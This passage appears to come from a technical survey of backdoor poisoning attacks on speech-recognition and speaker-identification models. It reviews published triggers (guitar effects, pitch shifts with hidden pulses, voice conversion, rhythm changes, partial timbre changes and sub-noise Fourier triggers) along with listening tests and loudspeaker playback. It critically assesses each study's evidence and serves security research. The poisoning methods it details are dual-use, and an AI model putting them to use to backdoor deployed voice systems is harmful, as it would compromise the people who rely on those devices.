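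These errors include any wrong word, but the attack success rate counts only "yes". If a clean model spread a 70 per cent error rate evenly over 29 wrong words, each would get about 2.4 per cent of the clips. The errors may be very uneven, since a network can assign most badly distorted clips to one word. Koffas and colleagues don't report how often the clean models output "yes", so it isn't known exactly how much the backdoor contributes to the success rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), which uses synthetic speech as the trigger, requires a successful trigger to have little effect on a clean model. At least three of the six guitar styles don't meet that requirement.

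The errors may also explain why clean-label poisoning worked with styles 3 and 5. It usually fails because the network already recognises the word in the poisoned clip, so learning the trigger barely reduces the loss. If the effects disguise the word, the loss on that clip is large, and the network can reduce it by learning to associate the style with "yes". No other word in the training set has that style, so no clip weakens the association. The disguise can't be the whole explanation, because style 0 caused as many errors as style 3 but didn't produce an effective clean-label attack.

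JingleBack's results still contrast sharply with those for short tones. Clean-label poisoning with a 7 kHz tone failed even when an experiment altered roughly 44 per cent of the target word's clips. At its highest poisoning rate of 1 per cent, JingleBack altered about 30 per cent of the "yes" clips, if the 30 words were equally common.

The team also tried styles 2 and 5 on speaker identification, with changed labels and 1 per cent poisoning. The attack succeeded 89.9 and 99.5 per cent of the time on recordings of five speakers, and 41.4 and 77.4 per cent of the time on 240 clips of 24 speakers from the TIMIT corpus. If 64 per cent of the TIMIT clips were used for training, as in the main experiment, 1 per cent of the training set was only one or two clips. A single distorted example may be enough to make a network this inaccurate (its F1 score was 0.57) assign other distorted clips to the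 target speaker, or the network may have favoured that speaker anyway. Testing the same distorted clips on a clean model would help to separate these explanations, but the published check covers only Speech Commands.

### Raised pitch with a hidden pulse

*PBSM* (2022) combined a transformation with an additive trigger. The attack raises the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, a factor of about 1.33. It then inserts a very short, loud pulse next to the loudest stretch of speech, so that the speech masks it. Listening tests are needed to determine whether people notice the pulse. Its position depends on the speech, so if the word starts later, the pulse also comes later.

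The experiments used 23,682 clips of ten words from Speech Commands, with nine tenths for training and log-mel features as input. The attacker controlled only the data and changed the labels. The experiments tested a convolutional network, a version of it with an LSTM layer, and ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network designed for images. With less than 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate averaged close to 90 per cent across the three networks. Clean accuracy changed by 0.64 percentage points on average.

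The team also tested the two parts of the trigger separately. On the plain convolutional network, the pulse alone worked better than the pitch change. On the network with the LSTM layer, the pitch change worked much better, and the pulse had almost no effect at poisoning rates below 1 per cent. ResNet18 also learned the pitch change at low rates but needed more poisoned clips before the pulse added anything.

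These results fit what is known about moved triggers. ResNet18 averages its features over the whole spectrogram, which dilutes a short pulse but not a change of pitch. The results also help to explain why LSTMs seemed to resist backdoors in the experiments with short tones, since much of that resistance disappears when the trigger lasts as long as the speech.

For comparison, the team used a 100 ms ultrasonic pulse in recordings sampled at 40 kHz. That rate is slightly too low to capture the original 21 kHz tone, which would alias to 19 kHz. The alias would still be far above the speech in Speech Commands, so any mistake probably made little difference.

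### Another person's voice

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who also designed the pitch attack, used a particular person's voice as the trigger in *VSVC*. Their voice-conversion network keeps the words of a recording but changes the speaker's timbre. The attacker converts some training clips to the chosen voice and gives them the target label. Later, any word converted to that voice should activate the backdoor.

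The experiments used the same 23,682 clips and log-mel features, again with a data-only attacker. With less than 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the success rate averaged close to 97 per cent across an LSTM, ResNet18, VGG16 and WideResNet. The LSTM was especially easy to attack. Its success rate was 92 per cent with 50 poisoned clips, 72 percentage points higher than with an ultrasonic pulse, and almost 100 per cent with 150 clips. Clean accuracy changed by an average of 0.45 points.

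The ultrasonic pulse did better on VGG16 and WideResNet at low poisoning rates. Cai and colleagues attribute this to how well these networks detect local patterns. So transforming the whole voice isn't always the easier attack, and an attacker who controls only the training data doesn't know which network the victim will use.

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model by using a different voice for each target label. To test this with three labels, Cai and colleagues compared the voices in a corpus of 109 speakers and chose three that differed widely. The attack succeeded slightly less often than with one target. Distinct voices worked better than randomly chosen ones, especially when few clips were poisoned. Similar voices with different labels would give the model partly conflicting training examples.

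The networks may not have learned the voice itself. Converted speech may contain small traces of the conversion, and with a single target the network could learn those instead. The three-target test is some evidence against this, since the same converter produced all three voices and the network still had to tell them apart, but it could have used traces specific to each voice. Real recordings of the three speakers would be a clearer test. If these activated the backdoor, people with similar voices might activate it too.

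Other experiments suggest that the approach doesn't depend on one voice converter. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites an attack that used a different converter and succeeded 99.94 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoning. Emotional delivery was a less reliable trigger. It needed a poisoning rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and its success rate varied with the emotion and the network, reaching 98.9 per cent at best. *SPBA* uses a speech language model to generate both timbre and emotion triggers, so one target model can contain several backdoors of different kinds.

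### Faster or slower speech

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes RSRT, an attack that changes how fast the speaker talks but not the pitch or timbre. RSRT finds the speech in a spectrogram, then repeats some of its columns to slow the speech down or merges neighbouring columns to speed it up. The content of each column stays nearly the same, so the pitch does too. A neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram, turns the result into sound. Finally, the attack adds silence at both ends to restore the original length.

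The attacker controls only the data and changes the labels. Yao and colleagues tested ten words from each release of Speech Commands on ResNet-34, an LSTM with attention, a transformer called KWS-ViT and an audio network called EAT-S. On the first release, with 150 to 200 poisoned clips, the attack succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time on every network, whether it doubled or halved the length of the speech. On the second release, with 250 to 300 clips, it succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy changed by about half a percentage point on the first release and 1 to 1.5 points on the second.

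They also varied the strength of the change and the number of poisoned clips. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Length of the altered speech | 50 clips | 100 clips | 150 clips | 200 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 87.6 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two thirds | 89.9 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| 1.2 times | 10.7 | 65.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| 1.5 times | 86.7 | 91.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
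| Twice | 78.0 | 87.9 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

The traces left by the vocoder and the added digital silence are not enough on their own to plant the backdoor with 50 poisoned clips. Every poisoned clip has these traces, and pure digital silence looks unlike anything a microphone records, so the network might have learned them instead of the rhythm. In the table, clips with speech only 1.2 times as long also have the traces, but with 50 of them the success rate was about what a clean model could score in a test with ten equally common words. The traces may contribute when there are more clips, since even this slight change reached 86.8 per cent with 200.

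Doubling the length also makes most words too long for the one-second clips. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a later attack on the same dataset, notes that the word usually fills more than half of a clip. Yao and colleagues don't explain what happens to the part that doesn't fit. If the attack cuts it off, the missing ending is part of the trigger.

The rhythm trigger also worked on speech emotion recognition. It succeeded 97 to 99.9 per cent of the time on two datasets and three networks, with 150 to 250 poisoned clips.

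### Changing only part of the voice

Voice conversion changes a whole utterance, so speaker-recognition software can detect it more easily. The attack in *Pmeta-TLA* changes the timbre of only some speech sounds. A pretrained network converts the clip into a sequence of numerical descriptions, and a clustering program groups similar descriptions, so that each group roughly corresponds to a set of similar sounds. The attack picks one group and replaces its members with the closest matches from recordings of the trigger speaker. A vocoder then turns the sequence back into speech.

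With one trigger voice and ordinary training, the attack succeeded 97.5 to 99.1 per cent of the time on four networks, with 350 to 450 poisoned clips drawn from ten words in the second release. With three voices and three target labels, it succeeded 97.1 to 98.8 per cent of the time and needed 400 to 450 clips for each voice. An attacker who controls only the training data could therefore plant three backdoors almost as reliably as one, but would have to alter at least 1,200 clips.

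The paper's main proposal requires control of training. It treats the clean task and each backdoor as separate tasks whose gradients can conflict. (A gradient gives the direction in which the weights should change.) Let $g_c$ be the gradient for clean speech and $g_k$ the one for backdoor $k$. If they point in opposing directions, so that $g_k\cdot g_c<0$, the training program removes the conflicting part:

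$$g_k\leftarrow g_k-\frac{g_k\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

The remainder is perpendicular to $g_c$. A small step in that direction strengthens the backdoor and barely changes the clean loss. The attacker combines this with meta-learning, which here means training the network on several backdoors so that it learns new ones quickly.

In a test with five backdoors, meta-learning alone reduced the number of poisoned clips needed per trigger by 100 on each network, and the gradient correction alone raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points. With both, the attack succeeded 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of the time. Once a model contained three backdoors, the attacker could add a fourth with 250 to 280 clips, and it worked at least 97 per cent of the time. The comparison tables omit clean accuracy, so they don't show whether the correction protected the clean task as intended.

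The position of the altered sounds within the word seemed to make no difference to the success rate. An analysis of variance comparing changes at the beginning, middle and end gave a p-value of 0.98. This shows that the network could learn the trigger in each position, but not that a trigger learned in one position would work in another. The description mentions no test in which the position changed between training and use, the condition that made short tones fail in flattened networks. Changing the timbre of only part of the word also loses some of the advantage of a trigger present throughout the speech.

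### Older attacks, repeated by others

Yao and colleagues also ran several older attacks on their own networks, as did *Pmeta-TLA*. These attacks include DABA, which uses music or everyday noise as the trigger. The table gives the range of attack success rates across four networks, in per cent, with the number of poisoned clips in brackets.

| Trigger | Yao and colleagues, first release | Yao and colleagues, second release | *Pmeta-TLA*, second release |
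|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern drawn on the spectrogram | 96.5–97.1 (300–350) | 94.6–96.7 (450–500) | – |
| Short sound designed to work at any position | 93.6–94.6 (300–350) | 92.2–94.7 (400–500) | 94.8–96.5 (500–600) |
| Music or everyday noise | 92.5–93.5 (400–450) | 91.7–95.8 (500–550) | 92.1–94.3 (450–500) |
| Ultrasonic tone | 93.6–96.4 (400–450) | 92.6–95.9 (550–600) | 93.5–95.4 (400–500) |
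| Raised pitch with a pulse | above 99.7 (300–400) | 98.5–99.9 (400–450) | 97.1–98.9 (350–450) |
| Another person's voice | above 99.9 (250–300) | 98.1–99.6 (350–400) | 97.3–99.3 (300–400) |
| Changed rhythm | above 99.9 (150–200) | 99.1–100.0 (250–300) | – |
| Partly changed timbre, one voice | – | – | 97.5–99.1 (350–450) |

In all three columns, voice transformations succeeded more often than added sounds, usually with fewer poisoned clips. The added sounds and the pixel pattern still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The pixel pattern's success is consistent with the argument that an image trigger also works on speech models when the attacker can write directly into the features.

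The comparison between pitch, voice and rhythm is fair on the attacker's powers, because all three attacks need access only to the data and change the labels, but it is less fair on the number of clips. Yao and colleagues increased the number for each attack and reported its highest success rate, so the number in brackets isn't the smallest that works. Cai and colleagues had needed only 150 clips to reach almost 100 per cent success on an LSTM with the voice trigger. The claim that rhythm needs fewer clips than voice would be more convincing if both had been tested with equal numbers.

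The partial timbre change can also be compared fairly with full voice conversion when each uses one voice and ordinary training. Their success rates differ by at most 0.2 percentage points on any network, or three clips in a test set of 1,500. The partial change needed 50 more poisoned clips every time, so any benefit has to come from being harder to detect. Comparing the meta-learning version with the older attacks is not a fair test of the trigger, because only the meta-learning version requires the attacker to control training.

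The short sound designed to work at any position has the opposite problem. The original attack by Shi and colleagues requires control of training, and neither paper explains how much of that procedure its authors kept. The figures in the table are lower than the original ones and may describe a weakened version of the attack.

The ultrasonic results are harder to explain because both papers use Speech Commands and neither mentions converting the clips to a higher sampling rate. Xin and colleagues found that the 21 kHz tone failed without this conversion. Success rates above 92 per cent suggest that the experimenters either converted the clips without saying so or added the tone in a way that turned it into a 5 kHz tone, which is audible and therefore a different attack.

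The poisoning rates are also uncertain. Yao and colleagues equate 50 clips with 0.22 per cent of the data, which implies about 23,000 clips in total, but they also equate 500 clips with about 1 per cent, which implies 50,000. *Pmeta-TLA* gives 65,000 clips for ten words and refers to *VSVC*, where 65,000 is the size of the full 30-word dataset. The second release has 3,872 clips of "stop", so ten words should have about 39,000. The numbers of poisoned clips are therefore safer to compare than the percentages. The two sets of results are also not independent, because Wenhan Yao and Weiping Wen worked on both papers.

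### Equal poisoning rates, and triggers in phase and padding

Xiong and colleagues, again including Wen, compared attacks on speaker identification under more equal conditions. Each attacker controlled only the data, changed the labels and poisoned 5 per cent of the recordings. The table shows success rates averaged over three networks and two datasets.

| Trigger | Average success (%) | Range (%) |
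|---|---|---|
| Raised pitch with a pulse | 99.9 | 99.8–100.0 |
| Speech at 0.8 times its speed | 97.9 | 92.6–99.9 |
| All-pass filter | 97.0 | 94.7–99.7 |
| Fixed phase values | 90.6 | 65.3–99.1 |
| Volume rising and falling in three cycles | 83.6 | 61.3–97.8 |
| Phase copied from a reference recording | 76.1 | 59.4–95.7 |
| Padding | 65.3 | 25.6–83.0 |

Changing the pitch and speed also worked well here, on a different task and with different networks. However, a poisoning rate of 5 per cent is high and may hide differences that would appear with fewer poisoned recordings.

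The three phase triggers show that the distinction between writing a fixed pattern into a recording and transforming what is already there doesn't depend on whether people can hear the change. Two of the triggers write the same phase pattern into every recording. The third, an all-pass filter, shifts the existing phases, and its results were more consistent across networks. This doesn't prove that a shared transformation is better than a shared pattern, because the three attacks also alter different frequencies by different amounts.

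Padding alters the end of the clip and leaves the voice unchanged, so this trigger does have a position. Ye and colleagues compared padding with JingleBack's guitar styles 3 and 5 on speaker recognition, poisoning 10 per cent of the data. Attacks using the two styles succeeded 94.8 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, which at least shows that another team could make JingleBack work.

### Warped and restyled images

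The closest image attacks also transform the whole input. *WaNet* (2021) warps each picture slightly and smoothly, using the warp itself as the trigger instead of a patch. Rhythm and pitch triggers warp a spectrogram in a similar way, but each along a single axis. Stretching speech in time changes its rhythm, and stretching it in frequency raises its pitch. A photograph's two axes are alike, so an attacker can't use them to separate two meaningful properties.

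Voice conversion is more like the attack in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), which uses a generative network to make ordinary pictures look as if they were taken at sunset. The sunset look is the trigger. The assumption that a trigger is a small pattern in a fixed place also fails for image attacks like this one, so its failure for voice transformations is not a difference between sound and images.

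In both image attacks, the network could learn something other than the intended trigger. *WaNet* reports that networks with high success rates had learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. The sunset attack adds a training step to keep the network from relying on simple, shallow features, so the attacker must control training.

In speech attacks that use a voice converter or vocoder, the network may likewise learn to detect traces of the software instead of the changed voice or rhythm. Experimenters could check for this by passing some clean training clips through the same software without changing the voice or rhythm, and keeping the clips' correct labels. Because the traces would then also appear in correctly labeled clips, a backdoor that still worked would have to depend on the voice or rhythm. None of the voice and rhythm experiments on keyword spotting described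 here reports this control.

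## Listening tests and measures of audibility

People can stop a poisoning attack by listening. A reviewer may hear something odd in a training clip and delete it, and someone in the room may notice a trigger coming from a loudspeaker. Attackers therefore try to make triggers hard to hear, often by limiting how much they change the audio's sample values. For example, Lan and colleagues keep every sample of their trigger between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small fraction of the largest value the file can hold.

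Image researchers set the same kind of limit. A common one lets each pixel change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, about 3 per cent, which few people notice in a photograph. In a sound file, 3 per cent of the maximum is 30 dB below the loudest possible sound. If the background hiss in a quiet recording is 60 dB below the maximum, a trigger of that size is 30 dB louder than the hiss and clearly audible in a pause. Pixel limits are imperfect too, because the same speckle is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, but sound covers a much wider range of levels.

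### Small changes people hear, and large ones they miss

The ear is far more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. A common approximation for the quietest audible tone, in decibels of sound pressure, is

$$T(f)=3.64\,f^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2}+0.001\,f^4$$

with $f$ in kilohertz. It gives 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz. A low tone that people can only just hear would therefore have to be 25 times smaller in amplitude to be equally faint at 3.3 kHz. A limit on sample values treats the two tones alike.

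Louder sounds also mask quieter ones. The effect is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, and it extends for a short time before and after the louder one. A faint click can be inaudible during a vowel but obvious in the silence that follows.

An additive trigger changes log-mel features most in the gaps in speech, which is also where people hear it best. Because these features approximate some properties of human hearing, an attacker who places the trigger where listeners are less likely to hear it also tends to make it harder for the model to detect.

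Lan and colleagues recognise that a slight noise can pass unnoticed in a noisy recording and sound harsh in a quiet one. They therefore rescale the trigger for each clip to reach a chosen signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert s\,\delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the clip, $\delta$ is the trigger and $s$ is the scaling factor. For a given clip, a higher ratio means a quieter trigger. Most of a clip's energy usually comes from the word rather than the background. Suppose the word and the trigger each last half a second and the ratio is 30 dB. Where they overlap, the trigger is 30 dB below the speech. If the background is 45 dB below the speech, the same trigger is 15 dB above the background during a pause. At a fixed ratio, a louder word also means a louder trigger, even if the room is silent.

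Large numerical changes can also be inaudible. Multiplying every sample by −1 changes each one by twice its amplitude, yet the recording sounds the same, whereas the equivalent change to a picture produces a negative. Sample-by-sample distance is even less useful for measuring the audibility of voice-transformation triggers, because slightly slower speech differs from the original at almost every sample.

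### Can people still recognise the word?

Listening tests can measure intelligibility, naturalness or suspicion, and researchers often treat a result for one as a result for another. A clip is intelligible if people can tell which word they heard, and natural if it sounds like an ordinary recording of a person. Whether it makes a reviewer suspicious is a separate question. A robotic "stop" can be clear and still sound wrong, and a natural-sounding bird call can become suspicious once the reviewer has heard the same bird in fifty clips.

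Koffas and colleagues measured intelligibility for JingleBack, the attack that uses guitar effects. They used 250 samples, each judged by three of the 30 participants. Random guessing would have been correct about 3 per cent of the time.

| Version of the clip | Words people recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 95 |
| Style 0: pitch raised by ten semitones | 71 |
| Style 1: distortion | 80 |
| Style 2: chorus | 89 |
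| Style 3: raised pitch, distortion and chorus | 45 |
| Style 4: chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86 |
| Style 5: louder, low frequencies removed, phaser | 86 |

Koffas and colleagues say the effects degrade the samples slightly. This is fair for styles 2, 4 and 5, but not for style 3, which left more than half of the words unrecognised. The test is too small to rank the milder effects. If the 750 judgments were split equally among the seven versions, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 9 points, so the difference between 86 and 89 per cent could be due to chance.

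People recognised words with the effects applied much better than unpoisoned models did. In style 0, people recognised 71 per cent of the words and the models about 30 per cent. In style 5, people recognised 86 per cent and the models between 30 and 57 per cent. It therefore isn't possible to tell from a listening test whether a trigger disrupts an unpoisoned model, or from the model's errors whether people can understand the clip.

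Whether clear speech helps the attacker depends on the labels. With clean-label poisoning, about 86 per cent of style 5 clips and 45 per cent of style 3 clips would pass a review like Warden's, in which a worker types the word, compared with 95 per cent of the originals. An attacker using style 3 would therefore have to submit more than twice as many clips as they needed. With dirty-label poisoning, clear speech hurts the attacker because a reviewer can hear that the label is wrong.

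Koffas and colleagues found that a stronger chorus or a higher volume made the attack more successful, especially with clean labels, and they recommend studying the trade-off between attack success and audio quality. Their listening test doesn't measure that trade-off because it used only one strength per style. They also didn't ask whether the clips sounded natural or suspicious.

### Would a reviewer suspect the clip?

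Lan and colleagues asked whether poisoned clips seem suspicious, which is closer to what a reviewer of training data must judge. They object to tests in which listeners judge how similar a poisoned clip is to its original, because a clip with a whistle, for example, can differ from the original without seeming suspicious. They also point out that nobody had run a listening test on the ultrasonic tone, the natural sounds or the position-independent trigger that Shi and colleagues call unnoticeable.

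Ten men and ten women recruited through a campus forum took part in a listening test of FlowMur's optimised trigger after learning the basics of backdoor attacks. In each of two tasks, every volunteer heard 100 clips and rated each one clean, suspicious or unsure. Seventy of the clips were untouched. In one task, the other 30 contained FlowMur's trigger at three levels. In the second task, they contained either FlowMur's trigger or a whistle at a fixed or varying position.

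The proportion of clips that people call clean depends partly on how suspicious they are in general. Signal detection theory separates this from their ability to hear a difference:

$$d'=z(p_{\text{untouched}})-z(p_{\text{triggered}})$$

where each $p$ is the proportion judged clean and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A value of 0 means that listeners can't tell the clips apart. The last column of the table, calculated from $d'$, estimates how often a listener who heard one clip of each kind would correctly pick the triggered one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

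| Clips | Judged clean (%) | $d'$ | Correct choice from a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78.4 | – | – |
| FlowMur, 20 dB | 32 | 1.25 | 81 |
| FlowMur, 30 dB | 68 | 0.32 | 59 |
| FlowMur, 40 dB | 72 | 0.20 | 56 |
| Whistle, fixed position | 19.5 | 1.65 | 88 |
| Whistle, varying position | 18 | 1.70 | 89 |

At 20 dB, most listeners noticed the trigger, and they called 62 per cent of the clips suspicious. Lan and colleagues describe the results at 30 and 40 dB as close to those for untouched clips. The 10-point gap at 30 dB is probably not chance, given 200 judgments of triggered clips and 1,400 of untouched ones, although only 20 people made them. Such a small difference would still be of little use to a reviewer, because deleting every clip that didn't seem clean would remove 32 per cent of the poisoned clips and 22 per cent of the good ones.

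The whistles did badly even though a whistle is an everyday sound. Volunteers answered "unsure" for about 45 per cent of the clips and called a little over a third suspicious. Lan and colleagues suggest that even a common sound attracts attention when it recurs often. This weakens the case for natural triggers such as rain and birdsong, at least where one person reviews many clips.

Repetition could also expose FlowMur. By default, the attack adds the same half-second sound to 70 per cent of the target word's clips, so someone working through that word's folder would hear it repeatedly. In the test at three loudness levels, only 30 per cent of the clips contained the sound. But a worker transcribing clips may notice less than a volunteer who has just learned about backdoors.

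The two tasks may also not be independent. Their results are the same for untouched clips (78.4 per cent) and for FlowMur at 30 dB (68 per cent), which is unlikely if the volunteers judged a separate set of clips for each task.

The attack became less successful above 30 dB. On a dataset of Persian football terms recorded in noisy places, its success rate dropped suddenly at 50 dB, but not on the quieter Speech Commands. The trigger is therefore both learnable by the network and rarely noticed by people only within a fairly narrow range, which depends on how noisy the recordings are.

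### Software in place of listeners

Yao and colleagues call their rhythm trigger imperceptible, but they did not test it with human listeners. They calculated PESQ for 500 clips, a standard measure that compares a processed recording with a reference and estimates how people would rate its quality, here on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Untouched clips scored 2.43, clips with slower speech 2.37, and clips with faster speech 2.25. Clips with another person's voice scored 2.15, those with raised pitch and a pulse 1.96, and those with music or everyday noise 1.04.

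These scores are weak evidence that people wouldn't notice the rhythm trigger. Comparing a recording with itself should give the highest possible score, so Yao and colleagues presumably compared the untouched clips with something else, but they don't say what. In addition, engineers designed PESQ to judge telephone connections, which don't double the length of a word. A person would certainly hear that the speech was slow, but it would take a listening test to show whether they would find it odd in a collection with thousands of speakers.

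The clips with the ultrasonic tone had a PESQ score of 1.54, although people can't hear a 21 kHz tone and PESQ doesn't cover frequencies that high. A speech recogniser also made errors on 10.5 per cent of the words in those clips. Both results support the suspicion that the tone had shifted to a lower, audible frequency.

Yao and colleagues ran two other automatic checks. Speaker-verification software classed the voice as unchanged in about 98 per cent of the rhythm clips but in fewer than 1 per cent of the voice-converted clips. The recogniser's word error rate was 1.1 to 1.3 per cent for changed rhythm and 1.2 per cent for a converted voice, so software could still recognise the words. The speaker check is useful only to a defender who has another recording of the same person, because unfamiliar voices are normal in crowdsourced data. Several hundred clips in one voice would be more unusual,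 because Warden's volunteers could record each word only a few times.

*Pmeta-TLA* describes its partly converted clips as natural to human ears but reports no listening test. It argues that NISQA and MOSNet, neural networks that predict how listeners would rate speech quality, can expose added sounds. It gives no scores for any trigger, including its own. Unlike PESQ, these networks don't need the original recording, so a defender could run them on a dataset whose clean version is lost.

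Such tools are useful for screening, but they are poor substitutes for listeners when a paper claims that nobody will notice a trigger. They predict average quality, which is closer to how natural a clip sounds than to whether it would make a listener suspicious. An ordinary clip from a cheap laptop microphone may score badly, while a poisoned clip from a good vocoder may score well because the vocoder has removed the noise. A reviewer may also notice a faint click in a pause that hardly changes the predicted rating.

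Software has an advantage over listeners when a defender looks for patterns across a whole dataset. A cluster of unusual scores among the clips labelled "go" is worth investigating even if each clip sounds fine. Before using the scores as evidence of what people hear, researchers would have to compare them with listeners' judgments of the same poisoned clips. Neither the listening tests for JingleBack and FlowMur nor the automatic checks on the rhythm trigger included this comparison.

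### A trigger below the background noise

Zhang and colleagues tried to make a trigger quieter than the noise already present. Their method starts with the Fourier heatmap, a tool from image research that shows which textures a classifier is sensitive to. They apply a second Fourier transform to the spectrogram to split it into these textures, which are ripples of different widths and directions.

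The attacker trains a clean model and adds one ripple at a time to the spectrograms. If $M_i$ is the spectrogram of clip $i$, $U_{jk}$ is a ripple and $Z$ gives the model's raw scores for all the words, the heatmap value is

$$H_{jk}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert Z(M_i)-Z(M_i+r\,v\,U_{jk})\big\rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of clips, $v$ sets the strength of the ripple and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. (The published formula also adds up all the ripples, which would make every value the same, so that is presumably a slip.) The attacker keeps the 5 per cent of ripples that change the scores most, about 800 for a spectrogram of 124 by 129 cells. They give these ripples a small strength, turn the result back into sound and lower the strength until they consider the sound inaudible.

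A data-only attacker stops there and mixes the trigger into training clips with changed labels. A training-controlling attacker also adjusts the trigger during training to minimise

$$L_b+0.5\,L_d+0.2\,L_h+L_s$$

$L_b$ is the usual backdoor loss. $L_d$ measures how much the trigger distorts the speech features, and $L_s$ penalises changes in the model's output when the trigger shifts in time. $L_h$ is meant to reduce energy at the frequencies people hear best, since a plain limit on sample values does not account for how hearing varies with frequency.

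The table gives the digital results with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. AudioMNIST is a collection of spoken digits. Zhang and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the trigger's power relative to environmental noise, so a more negative value means a quieter trigger. Lan and colleagues use the opposite convention.

| Attacker | Dataset | Convolutional: success (SNR) | Recurrent: success (SNR) | ResNet: success (SNR) |
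|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | Speech Commands | 99.7% (−22.1 dB) | 99.9% (−10.6 dB) | 99.9% (−24.8 dB) |
| Data-only | AudioMNIST | 99.9% (−14.6 dB) | 99.2% (−13.2 dB) | 99.6% (−19.8 dB) |
| Training-controlling | Speech Commands | 99.3% (−72.5 dB) | 99.0% (−38.4 dB) | 99.8% (−81.1 dB) |
| Training-controlling | AudioMNIST | 98.9% (−58.7 dB) | 99.1% (−30.2 dB) | 99.3% (−64.7 dB) |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. An attacker who controls only the data doesn't need to know the victim's network either. When Zhang and colleagues made the heatmap with one keyword spotter and attacked another, the success rate was still at least 93.1 per cent.

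An image tool therefore worked well on sound, and enough of the chosen texture survived the conversion to a waveform and back. It is less certain how much the heatmap contributed, because Zhang and colleagues don't compare its ripples with randomly chosen ones at the same loudness.

The lowest signal-to-noise ratios are difficult to believe. For a known signal in steady noise spread evenly over all frequencies, even an ideal detector can't do better than

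$$d'=\sqrt{n\cdot10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. A one-second clip at 16 kHz gives 9.9 for the trigger at −22.1 dB, which is ample. At −72.5 dB it gives 0.03, whereas being right 99 per cent of the time takes about 4.7. By this calculation, all six figures for the data-only attacker are plausible and five of the six for the training-controlling attacker are not.

Real noise is uneven across frequencies, so a trigger could do better by using the quietest ones. The measurement may also be misleading, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratio over a short period, such as the first 0.2 seconds, when the trigger may have been quieter than it was later. The environmental noise they measured may also have been louder than the noise in the clips.

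Even an accurate negative trigger-to-noise ratio wouldn't prove that people can't hear the trigger. The ear separates sound into bands, which are about 160 Hz wide around 1 kHz. If noise is spread evenly up to 8 kHz, only 2 per cent of its power falls in such a band. A 1 kHz tone 10 dB below the total noise is then 7 dB above the noise in its band, so people can hear it. Zhang and colleagues say they keep the trigger below the noise at every frequency, which would avoid this problem, but a single overall ratio can't confirm that they did.

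Zhang and colleagues ran no listening test, and their paper is inconsistent about how quiet the trigger is. The abstract and discussion give −3.54 dB for the data-only attack, much louder than any value in the table. In an office with speech at 60 dB and noise at 40 dB, which is close to their playback conditions, a trigger 3.54 dB below the noise would be about 24 dB below the speech. Lan and colleagues' volunteers judged only 32 per cent of clips clean when the trigger was 20 dB below the speech, and 68 per cent at 30 dB. The comparison is rough because the two triggers are different sounds, but some people would probably hear the trigger that Zhang and colleagues call completely inaudible.

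## Playback tests through real loudspeakers and microphones

In most of the experiments so far, software mixed the trigger into a recording and passed the result straight to the model. An attacker targeting a device in someone's living room usually has to play the trigger aloud, so the sound spreads out, bounces off the walls and enters the microphone together with speech and noise. Playback tests measure how often the attack still works.

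### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

A room impulse response describes how a room delays, reflects and weakens sound between a loudspeaker and a microphone. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted one extremely short click: first the direct sound, then weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture, then a fading tail. Every sample of a longer sound produces its own set of copies, and the microphone adds them all up. If $h$ is the impulse response and $\delta$ is the trigger, the recorded trigger is

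$$(h*\delta)[n]=\sum_{k} h[k]\,\delta[n-k]$$

This operation is called convolution. When someone speaks while the trigger is playing, the microphone records

$$y=h_s*x+h_t*\delta+v$$

where $x$ is the speech, $v$ is background noise, $h_s$ is the impulse response from the person's mouth to the microphone and $h_t$ is the one from the loudspeaker. In the digital experiments with added sounds, the model simply received $x+\delta$.

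The two impulse responses differ because the person and the loudspeaker are in different places. In open air, doubling the distance weakens a sound by 6 dB. Suppose a trigger is 30 dB below the speech when both come from the same distance. If the user speaks half a metre from the microphone and the loudspeaker is 2 metres away, the trigger's direct sound arrives 42 dB below the speech. The attacker can turn up the volume, but people near the loudspeaker will then hear the trigger more clearly. A sticker on a road sign doesn't have this problem, because the sticker and the sign shrink together in the image as the camera moves away.

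Reflections change the trigger's spectrum. When a loudspeaker and a microphone are 2 metres apart and each is 1.5 metres from a wall, sound that bounces off the wall travels 3.6 metres. It arrives 4.7 milliseconds after the direct sound, with about half the amplitude if the wall absorbs a little. At some frequencies the two copies reinforce each other and raise the level by 3.5 dB. At others they partly cancel and lower it by 6 dB. Each peak is about 107 Hz from the next dip. A trigger that covers many frequencies keeps roughly the same average level, but a pure tone may fall in a dip. At 7 kHz, moving the microphone by a few centimetres can shift the tone from a peak to a dip.

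The room's reverberation also spreads a trigger out in time. If sound in a room takes half a second to fade by 60 dB, the echoes of a click lose only 12 dB in a tenth of a second, so they affect about ten more spectrogram frames.

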